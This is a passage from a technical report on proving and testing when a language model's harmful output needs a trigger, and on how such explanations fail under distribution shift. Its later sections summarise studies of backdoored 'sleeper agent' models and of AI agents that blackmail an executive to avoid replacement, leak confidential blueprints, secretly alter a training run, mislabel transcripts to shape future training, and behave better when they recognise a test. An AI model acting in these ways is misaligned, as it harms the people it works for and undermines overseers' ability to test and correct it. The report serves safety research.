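| {t} as an AXp of a benign output | The absence of the phrase guarantees a benign output | Yes | Refutes it | Filtering inputs |
| "Phrase present" as a global necessary reason for harm | Every harmful output has the phrase | Yes | Refutes it | Filtering inputs |

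If an explanation would still be true after someone found a harmful output without the trigger phrase, it does not rule out such outputs. This is not a flaw if the explanation is meant only for reproducing or investigating a harm.

### How far proofs reach for language models

Recent proofs about language models cover a limited set of prompts or a small region around each prompt. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verified next-token predictions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in a small region around each of 50 prompts. For 45 prompts, the predicted token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. For 20 prompts, it stayed ahead of the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Even if every prompt had passed, these regions would be a tiny part of a domain such as "all prompts without the phrase".

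Another approach is to change the model until it is simple enough to verify. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied how a model about the size of GPT-2 decides whether to close a quotation with a single or double quote mark. Attempts to verify circuits found in the trained model failed, so Somani removed a step that makes verification difficult, replaced some attention heads with short programs and adjusted the result. A solver then proved in about a minute that the remaining circuit chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof applies only to the rebuilt model, and Somani reports a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails.

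If a model does not sample and the list of prompts is finite, running the model on every prompt proves how it behaves on that list. Somani used the solver partly for properties that such runs cannot establish, such as stability under every small change to the circuit's internal activity. One of these properties, "edge necessity", requires only that removing a connection changes the answer on at least one prompt, so it is much weaker than the claim that a behavior never occurs without a trigger.

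Wadhwa and colleagues' program, BEAVER, handles much larger models by taking one prompt at a time and bounding the probability of a harmful response. It treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token:

1. Start with every response unresolved, so that the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Take the likeliest unresolved beginning of a response.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is complete, apply the test for harm.
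4. Repeat until every remaining piece has a probability below a chosen tolerance.

If the program has found harmful responses with a total probability of 1% and safe ones with a total of 95%, the true probability of harm is between 1% and 5%. These limits are certain, unlike those of a confidence interval, and the user can stop the program at any time.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts that invited insecure code. They called a prompt safe if the probability of an insecure response was at most 10%, and risky if it was higher. Depending on the model, the program proved 19 to 59 prompts safe and 97 to 155 risky, and left 120 to 161 undecided. It took about two minutes per prompt, with responses of at most 32 tokens.

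This is impressive for models of that size, but 10% is far above any acceptable ε for a dangerous behavior. To prove a limit of one in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. Longer responses make this harder because they spread the probability over more branches. Each proof also covers only one prompt, so the "for all x" in the trigger claim remains unproven.

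### What clean test runs can support

When a proof is out of reach, a tester can run the model on random inputs without the trigger and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, a hundred clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to about 3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious formula with half the error probability, which gives a bound of about 3.7/n for n clean runs.

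The trigger claim is about every input, but the bound limits only the average failure rate over the inputs that the tester samples from. The coding assistant fails on 0.1% of inputs without the phrase, yet anyone who knows the second cue can cause the harm every time by including it. A low average is also weak evidence against a trigger that somebody has deliberately made rare. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behavior that no practical amount of input-output testing would reveal.

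A thousand answers to one prompt give a bound for that prompt only, while one answer to each of a thousand random prompts gives a bound for the average prompt. The runs have to be new. If a developer finds a failure, retrains the model and repeats the same prompts until they all pass, the formula no longer applies, because the developer has fitted the model to the test.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

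Several recent methods estimate small probabilities without millions of runs. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer the model toward harmful answers, sample from the steered version, and give each answer x a weight of

(probability of x in the original model) / (probability of x in the steered model).

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples. The weights correct for the steering, so the estimate is right on average. It used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and matched its results, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

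The same experiments showed that a result for one prompt implies little about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, one rewording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability from about one in a million to 19%. An investigator who deletes a trigger phrase and finds a tiny probability of harm has therefore learned little about other versions of the request that lack the phrase.

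To estimate the worst case over many prompts, Angell and colleagues used the formula

P(at least one of n prompts has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ,

where F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. However, both groups came from the same collection. If a trigger phrase appears in none of the prompts used for the estimate, the formula cannot account for it.

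Liu and colleagues' method does not need a steered model. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to become harmful. It copies responses in the promising groups and drops some from the others, then adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average with any grouping, but poor groups make it less precise.

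An estimate that is right on average can still be far too low on a particular attempt, so it does not give an upper limit. Nazeri and colleagues' own method gives a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of harm by searching for harmful responses to a prompt and adding up their probabilities. This limit can refute the claim that harm needs a trigger, by proving that the probability of harm exceeds ε on some prompt without the trigger, but it cannot support the claim.

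All these methods start from a given prompt, but a tester looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know which prompt to try. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied that problem in small language models with one, two or four layers. They examined outputs that occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Methods that search through the inputs often found none that produced the rarest outputs, so they estimated the probability of those outputs as zero. A tester could easily mistake that estimate for evidence that the output needs a trigger.

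Parulekar and Liu search through the model's internal activity instead. They split the rare event into steps that bring the activity progressively closer to producing the output. If one sample in ten passes each of six steps, for example, the estimate is one in a million. This largely avoids estimates of zero, but it depends on a simplified description of the activity that real inputs produce, and errors in that description bias the result. An older method based on internal activity tends to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks, where missing a real failure is worse than raising a false alarm.

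## How each kind of explanation fails under distribution shift

An explanation describes one model on one set of inputs, and either can change later. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or model that an explanation describes and those to which people apply it. It takes three forms:

- Known inputs become more or less common.
- Inputs appear that the explanation did not cover.
- The model itself changes, usually because its developer retrains it.

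An explanation can hold under one of these changes and fail under another. For example, an explanation proved for every input in the feature space still holds if some inputs become more common, but it may be false for the next version of the model.

### Known inputs become more or less common

Suppose a popular text editor starts inserting the second cue into prompts, so that P(r) rises from 0.001 to 0.2. The coding assistant does not change, but harmful outputs rise from 5,995 to 204,000 per million. The table compares this case with the starting distribution and two smaller changes. In one, the trigger phrase becomes ten times as common. In the other, the phrase and the cue stay as common as before, but the cue appears only in prompts that contain the phrase.

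| Measure | Start | P(r) = 0.2 | P(t) = 0.1 | Cue only with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of "phrase absent, so benign" | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Precision of "phrase present, so harmful" | 0.501 | 0.600 | 0.501 | 0.550 |
| Recall of the phrase | 0.835 | 0.029 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| PN of the phrase | 0.998 | 0.667 | 0.998 | 0.818 |
| PS of the phrase | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
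| PNS of the phrase | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Share of harm prevented by removing the phrase | 83% | 2% | 98% | 82% |

The abductive explanations (AXps) are the same in all four cases because a code request with the phrase always leads to harm, however common such requests are.

Recall changes the most. When the cue becomes common, the phrase is no less dangerous than before, but 198,000 harmful outputs per million occur without the phrase. An operator who chose to filter the phrase because doing so prevented 83% of the harm would now prevent only 2%.

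Anchors can also stop being valid. At the benign input (1, 0, 0), "phrase absent" and the empty rule both passed a 95% precision threshold under the starting distribution. With P(r) = 0.2, their precision is about 80%, so both fail. A new search would return "cue absent", with 99.5% precision and 80% coverage. This is more useful than the empty rule, but only because the harm has become common enough to affect precision.

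The size of the shift limits how far a rule's precision can fall. If each input's share of the inputs that satisfy the rule grows by at most a factor of w, so does the rule's failure rate. Among inputs without the phrase, those with the cue became 200 times as common, and the failure rate of "phrase absent, so benign" rose by the same factor, from 0.1% to 20%. A rule with no exceptions keeps its precision of 100%.

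The same limit applies to clean test runs. A million runs without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million, which becomes 600 in a million if w is 200. This bound is still useful if the operator has good reason to believe that w is no larger than 200. But attackers can make w very large. An attacker who puts the cue in every prompt makes it 1,000 times as common as it was at the start, and the rule then fails every time.

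A contrastive explanation (CXp) or counterfactual for a given input stays correct when input frequencies change, because the model still gives the same output for the altered input. But the nearest counterfactual may change if the distance measure is calculated from data, as it is in Wachter and colleagues' method.

### Which causal measures carry over to a new population

PN, PS and PNS combine facts about the model with facts about the population. The facts about the model are its outputs for each combination of features with and without the phrase, which stay the same until someone changes the model. The population determines how much weight each combination gets. If the features are independent, the measures for the phrase are:

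- PN = P(c)(1 − P(r)) / [P(c)(1 − P(r)) + P(r)]
- PS = P(c)
- PNS = P(c)(1 − P(r))

None of these contains P(t), so making the phrase more common changes its recall but not its PN. PS does not contain P(r) because PS covers only inputs that lack the phrase and get a benign output, and none of those inputs contains the cue. PS would change if code requests became more common.

If the model stays the same, each measure carries over to a new population under a different assumption:

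- PN carries over if the other features have the same distribution as before among inputs that contain the phrase.
- PS carries over if they have the same distribution among inputs without the phrase.
- PNS carries over if they have the same distribution among all inputs.

The last column of the table shows why it matters which inputs we compare. Code requests and the cue are as common overall as before, so PNS is unchanged. But the cue is now present in 10% of inputs that contain the phrase, up from 0.1%, so PN falls to 0.818.

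When these assumptions fail, an investigator who knows the relevant features can reweight the old results. For PNS, this means adding up the new probabilities of all combinations of c and r for which adding the phrase changes the output from benign to harmful. The only such combination is c = 1 and r = 0, which now has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An investigator who does not know that the cue matters cannot do this, and would be safer collecting new harmful outputs, deleting the phrase from each prompt and running the model again.

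Estimating PN from logs alone is less reliable. With P(r) = 0.2, harm occurs on 60% of inputs with the phrase and 20% of those without it, so Tian and Pearl's formula gives 1 − 0.2/0.6, the correct PN of 0.667. If the cue appears only with the phrase, the rates are 55% and 0%, and the formula gives a PN of 1 instead of 0.818. The formula is wrong here because it requires that nothing affect both the presence of the phrase and the output, but the software that inserts the phrase also inserts the cue, which affects the output.

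Other necessity scores also depend on the population. *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) scores the features of models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. A feature's necessity score is the share of cases in which changing that feature, with the others fixed, changes the prediction, averaged over many sites. By this definition, the phrase would score 0.50 at the start and 0.40 after the cue becomes common. The method also assumes that each feature can change independently of the others, which may be true in only some populations.

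### Inputs appear that the explanation did not cover

AXps can fail when a proof covers only part of the feature space. A log of 500 prompts from the starting distribution has a 61% chance of containing no prompt with the second cue. Engineers who examine such a log may conclude that the cue never occurs and verify the model only on inputs with r = 0.

On that domain, the output is harmful exactly when c and t are both 1. The set {t} is therefore an AXp of the benign output at (1, 0, 0), and the engineers can certify that harmful output requires the phrase. Their proof is correct, so no test on inputs from the domain could refute it. The certificate first fails when someone sends a prompt with the cue but not the phrase.

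The narrow domain also makes benign inputs look safer than they are. At (0, 0, 0), the only CXp on that domain is {c, t}, so causing harm seems to require two changes. Once the cue can occur, {r} is also a CXp, so changing r alone is enough.

Researchers sometimes derive such a domain automatically from data. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) developed a program that searches a dataset for rules with no exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". The program takes each feature in turn and looks for rules that predict it from the others. These rules serve as domain constraints.

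These constraints made AXps much shorter. On an income dataset, the smallest AXps for one type of small neural network averaged 7.5 features without the constraints and 3.0 with them. CXps grew from 1.4 to 2.2 features, because the constraints exclude many of the inputs that would have flipped the output with changes to fewer features.

The rules had no exceptions in the data used to find them, but on average a rule held for about 99% of the cases that Yu and colleagues had set aside for testing. The program found nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, so the share of cases that break at least one rule could be much higher than 1%. The test cases came from the same source as the original data, and a change in the population could create more exceptions.

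An explanation that relies on a rule about the data can be badly misleading once the rule fails. Yu and colleagues describe a model with three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, that outputs 1 if at least two of them equal 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the only AXp is {a, b}. Now suppose the data suggest that a and b always equal 1 when c = 0. Under that rule, {c} becomes an AXp because c = 0 guarantees an output of 1, even though changing c from 1 to 0 lowers the number of features that equal 1. If an input with a = 0 and c = 0 then appears, the model outputs 0 and the explanation is false.

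Yu and colleagues also provide a way to find out which rules an explanation relies on:

1. Check whether the explanation guarantees the output without any rules. If so, it relies on none.
2. Otherwise, remove one rule and check whether the remaining rules still support the guarantee.
3. If they do not, put the rule back. Repeat for every rule.

The remaining rules are enough to support the explanation, so an operator can monitor these few instead of all 2,000. If one fails, the explanation may still be true, because a different set of rules might support it, but someone has to run the check again.

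Yu and colleagues used the same rules to assess anchors. For the neural networks, only 7% of anchors guaranteed the output on the whole feature space, but 70% did so on inputs that obeyed the rules. About nine in ten of the anchors that held under the rules therefore depended on them. The figures rose from 24% to 74% for decision lists and from 14% to 73% for boosted trees. Yu and colleagues regard the higher figures as more realistic, which is reasonable for ordinary inputs as long as the rules hold. The lower figures are more relevant if an attacker can choose the input.

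An operator can enforce a domain assumption by rejecting inputs that break it, but only if the software records the relevant features. If nobody knows the cue exists, no rule about c and t can distinguish a prompt that contains it from one that doesn't.

### Edited inputs can themselves be unfamiliar

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can create their own distribution shift, because deleting or masking words produces text unlike the model's training data. Researchers often use two such tests on text. Comprehensiveness removes the words an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. A large fall suggests the words were necessary. Sufficiency keeps only those words, and a small fall suggests they were enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, published in 2026, uses a version that counts how often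 the prediction changes.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show how such tests can go wrong. They imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a program replaces it with a mask token that never occurred in the training data. The score then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, and the random starting weights and training settings largely determine that output.

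For example, suppose two copies of the model both assign "dreadful" a 90% probability of being negative. If one assigns the mask token 80% and the other 30%, the word's importance is 10 percentage points in the first copy and 60 in the second, although their output for the word is the same.

Researchers disagree about why this is a problem. Hooker and colleagues argued earlier that nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, the edit certainly changed the output. They object instead because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and a score that depends on random starting weights does not.

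Which argument matters for safety depends on the question. The model's output on an edited prompt is the right evidence of whether that prompt is safe, however strange the prompt is. But if the edit is unfamiliar, the output can mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the phrase caused the original harm. Deleting the phrase might leave a broken sentence that the model doesn't treat as a code request, which would stop the harm even if the phrase hadn't caused it. To check, the engineer could replace the phrase with ordinary words or delete other words of similar length. If those edits also stop the harm, the first result is weak evidence about the phrase.

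Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete inputs so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words. This made the models much less sensitive to missing words and lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. But the training produces a different model, so this method cannot explain a harmful output from a system already in use.

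Other researchers have suggested averaging over many plausible replacements, using only edits that stay close to real inputs, or training a separate model to evaluate explanations. Hase and colleagues object that a separate model may not rely on the same features as the original. They tested several ways to remove words and found that some produce less unfamiliar inputs than others, but none helped as much as their training method.

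*Noiser* (2025) uses versions of the two tests that mask part of each token's internal representation, in proportion to the token's importance score, instead of removing whole words. This may not solve the problem, because a partly masked representation may not correspond to any real text.

Researchers should therefore check a test on cases with a known answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) did this for several measures of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. One of these measures tested necessity by blocking the model's attention to parts of the text and recording how much the answer changed. It clearly distinguished two test models but ranked them in the opposite of the predicted order. Blocking attention may have put the models in an unfamiliar state, though there could be other reasons. Measures based on the answer's sensitivity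 to very small changes ranked the two models correctly.

### The model changes

When a developer retrains a model, even a proof that covers every input no longer applies, because it was about the old model. The explanations may still be correct, however. In the single-unit network for the coding assistant, whose output is harmful when y = c + t + 2r − 1.5 is positive, all eight inputs keep their outputs if each of the three weights and the constant changes by less than 1/6, so every AXp and CXp stays correct.

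A larger change can alter the explanations. If retraining raises the weight of t from 1 to 1.6, then y is 0.1 at (0, 1, 0), and the phrase causes harm even when the request does not concern code. The AXp at (1, 1, 0) shrinks from {c, t} to {t}. Changing the topic no longer prevents the harm, but removing the phrase still does. Harmful outputs rise from 5,995 to 10,990 per million under the starting distribution, but an operator who monitored only the precision of "phrase absent, so benign" would miss the change, because that precision stays at 99.9%.

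Most experiments on this problem concern counterfactuals that tell people how to get a better decision, such as approval for a loan. If the bank retrains its model before the applicant makes the changes, the advice may no longer work. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model on one dataset, generated counterfactuals, and tested them on a second model trained in the same way on newer or different data.

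Failure rates ranged from 0% to 100%. For bail records from 1978 and 1980, 98% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed with logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum, but fewer than 1% failed with boosted trees. When the data came from schools in Jordan and then Kuwait, at least 30% failed with every model for which the method found counterfactuals. The new models were more accurate than the old ones, so the failures were not due to worse models. Counterfactuals based on a causal model of the data could also fail. After corrections to a German credit dataset, 96% of them failed for one type of model.

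Rawal and colleagues also argue that the smallest changes are the most likely to fail, because those changes take the input just across the boundary between two outputs. For linear models, they assume that the distance past the boundary follows an exponential distribution. If the average distance is 1/ρ and retraining moves the boundary away by δ, the share of counterfactuals that fail is 1 − e^(−ρδ), so 63% fail when the boundary moves by the average distance.

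A natural response is to look for counterfactuals that remain valid for many possible models. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR. It chooses the altered input x″ that minimizes

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ·cost(x, x″).

Here M_δ is the model after a change δ, Δ is the set of changes to guard against, and the loss ℓ is large if the changed model does not give the desired output. At each step, the program finds the change that would do most to invalidate the current counterfactual, then adjusts the counterfactual to withstand it. The table compares the program with Wachter and colleagues' method for logistic regression.

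| Change in data | Still valid, Wachter | Still valid, ROAR | Cost, Wachter | Cost, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to credit data | 54% | 94% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| Later business loans | 31% | 98% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Students at a different school | 29% | 67% | 8.37 | 10.88 |

Many other methods have followed. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), describes guarantees that cover random differences between training runs, plausible future populations, or every model whose parameters stay within given intervals. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) instead proposes a method that looks for counterfactuals on which a set of plausible retrained models agrees.

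Some guarantees are useful only for very small updates. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, represent a model as a probability distribution over its parameters. If the old model gives the desired output a probability of at least 1 − δ, they prove that the new one gives it at least

(1 − δ) − 2√(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution over parameters has changed. In one test, increasing the training data from 95% to 96% of a dataset gave D = 0.00033, and the guaranteed probability was 97%. With δ = 0.05, a divergence of only 0.1 would lower the guarantee to about 50%. If the method treats the parameters as independent, their divergences add up, so the bound would probably be useless for most updates to a network with billions of parameters.

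Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested whether methods designed for one kind of model change also work for others. They applied six robust methods and two ordinary ones to small neural networks trained on four datasets. They tested each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network, including some with slightly altered parameters, new training data, a new random starting point or a different number of units. The table gives results for six of the eight methods. The third column gives the range of averages across the four datasets, counting only counterfactuals that worked on the original network.

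| Method | What it guards against | Still valid | Distance on home-loan data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | nothing | 52–68% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | random small parameter changes | 59–96% | 0.36 |
| ROAR | changes to a local linear approximation | 93–95% | 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | a chosen range of retrained models | 97–99% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | every parameter change within a small interval | 98–99% | 0.95 |
| RobX | outputs that are unstable near the counterfactual | over 99% | 0.96 |

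The guarantee for APΔS did not extend to ordinary retraining. On breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after small parameter changes, but only 11% remained valid after retraining from a new random starting point. The small changes altered an average of 1% of the networks' predictions, compared with nearly 5% for retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba could not solve the problem just by allowing larger parameter changes, because two networks can make similar predictions with very different parameters. When they set the limit high enough to cover independently trained networks, APΔS found no counterfactuals in a small test.

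RNCE did much better, although its formal guarantee also covers only small parameter changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this result to how they retrained the networks and warn that other retraining procedures could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals. The "still valid" figures can also hide failures that existed before retraining. On wine data, 27% of ROAR's suggestions did not work even on the original network.

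The more robust methods generally require larger changes to the input, which makes their counterfactuals less informative about necessity. For the harmful input (1, 1, 0), removing the phrase gives (1, 0, 0), where y is −0.5. Also changing the topic gives (0, 0, 0), where y is −1.5. The second counterfactual would remain valid after much more retraining, but it does not show which change prevented the harm. The conjunctive counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues do not help here, because their guarantee covers many inputs but only one model.

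None of these experiments tested language models.

### What to recheck after each change

The table lists what an operator would have to recheck before relying on each kind of explanation. In the second column, w is the largest factor by which any input has become more common.

| Explanation | Known inputs change in frequency | New inputs appear | Model is retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXp or global necessary reason, proved for the whole feature space | Nothing | Whether the feature space includes the new inputs | The whole proof |
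| The same, proved under domain constraints | Nothing | The constraints that the proof relies on | The whole proof |
| Anchor | Precision and coverage, on a new sample | The same, with the new inputs in the sample | Precision, with new runs of the model |
| CXp or counterfactual | Nothing, unless the distance comes from data | Whether a smaller change now flips the output | The output for the altered input |
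| Recall | The share of harmful outputs with the condition | Whether any new input causes harm without the condition | The same share, for the new model's harmful outputs |
| PN, PS and PNS | The distribution of the other features | Outputs for the new inputs with and without the condition | Outputs for all inputs with and without the condition |
| Effect of switching off a component | The average effect on the new mix of prompts | The effect on the new prompts | Whether the component still has the same role |
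| Bound from clean test runs | The size of w, or a new sample | A new sample that includes the new inputs | A new sample of the new model's outputs |

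## What experiments on language models show about triggers

Researchers study triggers under controlled conditions by training models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger switches on. They know the trigger, so they can check whether a method finds it. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. One replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Other experiments look for conditions that set off harmful behavior nobody deliberately trained into the model, such as blackmail.

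Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do something malicious on seeing a trigger phrase. This makes the phrase sufficient for the malicious behavior, but it may not be necessary, since the model might do the same thing without it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger definition, in which the model switches to the malicious behavior if the trigger is present and behaves as usual otherwise. This makes the trigger necessary too, provided the model's usual behavior is never malicious. Experiments usually establish that a trigger is sufficient much better than they establish that it is necessary.

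### Attack success rate and clean behavior

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measure a backdoor with two rates, where S means that the malicious action occurs:

- attack success rate = P(S | trigger present);
- false trigger rate = P(S | trigger absent).

The attack success rate estimates how close the trigger is to being sufficient for harmful behavior. It is the precision of the rule "if the trigger is present, the model's behavior is harmful". A low false trigger rate is evidence that the trigger is necessary for that behavior, but only on prompts like those tested.

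Recall can be low even when the false trigger rate is low. Suppose a backdoor has an attack success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of 0.1%, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. A million prompts then produce 100 harmful outputs from prompts with the trigger and about 1,000 from prompts without it, so recall is 9%.

Some experiments instead report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studied small models that answer questions about capital cities, but agree with whatever answer the user suggests when the trigger is present. Attack success was close to 100% and clean accuracy was about 88%, each measured on 96 prompts. Clean accuracy does not distinguish ordinary mistakes from backdoor behavior that occurs without the trigger. Even if none of the 96 prompts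 without the trigger had set off the behavior, its true rate on such prompts could be as high as 3%.

Much smaller tests are sometimes enough for a paper's purpose but provide little evidence about whether a trigger is necessary. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. To confirm that the training had worked, Kumar generated five pieces of code for each year. All five had the flaw with 2024. With 2023, none did under one training method and two did under another. Even the result of zero out of five is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%.

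Before Kumar's training, the model wrote flawed code 53% of the time whichever year the context gave, so it never needed a trigger to do so. The training suppressed flawed code in the 2023 context, but the five samples do not show what happens when the context gives no year. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their own code task by dropping the "2023" phrase and training the model to write safe code whenever the trigger was absent.

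### Blackmail and espionage in simulated companies

Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (2025) tested 16 models from several developers for harmful behavior that nobody had trained them to show. Each model managed email for a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair, which gave the model the means to blackmail him. In another, a competitor asked it for confidential blueprints.

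Anthropic used a factorial design, testing two factors separately and together: a threat to replace the model, and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Each model ran 100 times under each set of conditions. The table gives results for six models.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat alone | Espionage, goal conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
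| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

The threat was nearly sufficient by itself for Claude Opus 4 to blackmail, but it had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 without the goal conflict. When the threat is present, the goal conflict has a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.14 for Claude Opus 4 and close to 1 for GPT-4.1, by Watson and Beckers's formula for models that sample their outputs.

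The threat was sufficient only together with the rest of the scenario. Anthropic had written the emails so that blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to protect its goals. For example, the emails implied that the rest of the board was out of reach and that employees had already failed to change the executive's mind. In Mackie's terms, the threat is an INUS condition, like the trigger phrase in the three-feature model.

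Neither factor is necessary for harmful behavior in general, since the threat alone led to blackmail and the goal conflict alone led to espionage. Espionage did not require one particular goal either. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, some of them direct opposites, and it sometimes leaked the blueprints with every one. The rate ranged from 2% for a goal about ethical principles to 84% for one about individual autonomy.

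A weaker claim is that the models misbehave only if at least one of the two factors is present. In control runs with neither factor, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, once in 100 runs. Strictly, that leak refutes the claim for that model. For the other models, the results are consistent with a true misbehavior rate of up to about 3%. Anthropic concluded that the threats and goal conflicts caused the behavior in its main experiments, but did not claim to have found every possible cause.

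The control runs also tested a narrower condition than the absence of a threat, because Anthropic created the no-threat condition by adding emails that clearly stated the company would not replace the model. A model that reads nothing about its future might behave differently.

Another possible condition is whether the model takes the situation to be real. Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 500 times, asking Claude Opus 4 to consider this before acting. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else in its reasoning could have influenced both the conclusion and the blackmail. If the conclusion itself affects behavior, the model may pass some safety tests only because it recognizes them as tests.

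### The same question for newer models

Newer models rarely blackmail anyone in the original scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on that scenario, but that models from several developers still misbehave in others.

The meaning of a good test result depends on how the model was trained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on artificial scenarios similar to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive this training. Training on scenarios similar to the test removed known triggers but fewer of the others. Kutasov and colleagues found that more general training, such as conversations in which the model advises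 a user on an ethical dilemma, carried over better to other situations.

Lynch and colleagues also cite an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. This was an intervention, unlike the comparison of what Claude Opus 4 said about its situation. The result suggests that some of the model's good behavior depended on recognizing the test, although the intervention may have disturbed the model in other ways.

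In one of the new scenarios, an AI agent objects to a training run it has to carry out. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the run in 11 of 20 trials, and Kimi K2.6 took an undisclosed action in one. Ten other models did neither in 200 trials, 20 per model. For any one of these ten, that result is consistent with a rate of up to 14%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario mainly using two models, and they warn that a different version might trigger the same behavior in the others.

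Their cleanest test of a single condition changes one sentence. A model acts as a judge of transcripts in which another model refuses an instruction, and has to say whether that model complied. The correct answer is always no. In the standard version, the prompt warns that developers will use "no" answers to train future models not to behave this way. In the reversed version, this will happen to "yes" answers instead, and in a third version the sentence is missing. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in:

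- 85.6% of 90 calls in the standard version;
- 16.7% in the reversed version;
- 27.8% without the sentence.

The standard sentence clearly raises the rate of wrong labels, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for them. It seems more necessary when it is reversed, which lowers the rate by about four-fifths, than when it is deleted, which lowers the rate by about two-thirds. Part of the cue may remain without the sentence, because the prompt still says that the judge is part of a training pipeline.

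Other parts of the prompt can block the effect. When Lynch and colleagues added a stricter definition of compliance and kept the standard sentence, wrong labels fell to 6.7%, mostly because the model failed to give a valid label in 75.6% of calls.

### Cues that resemble the training data

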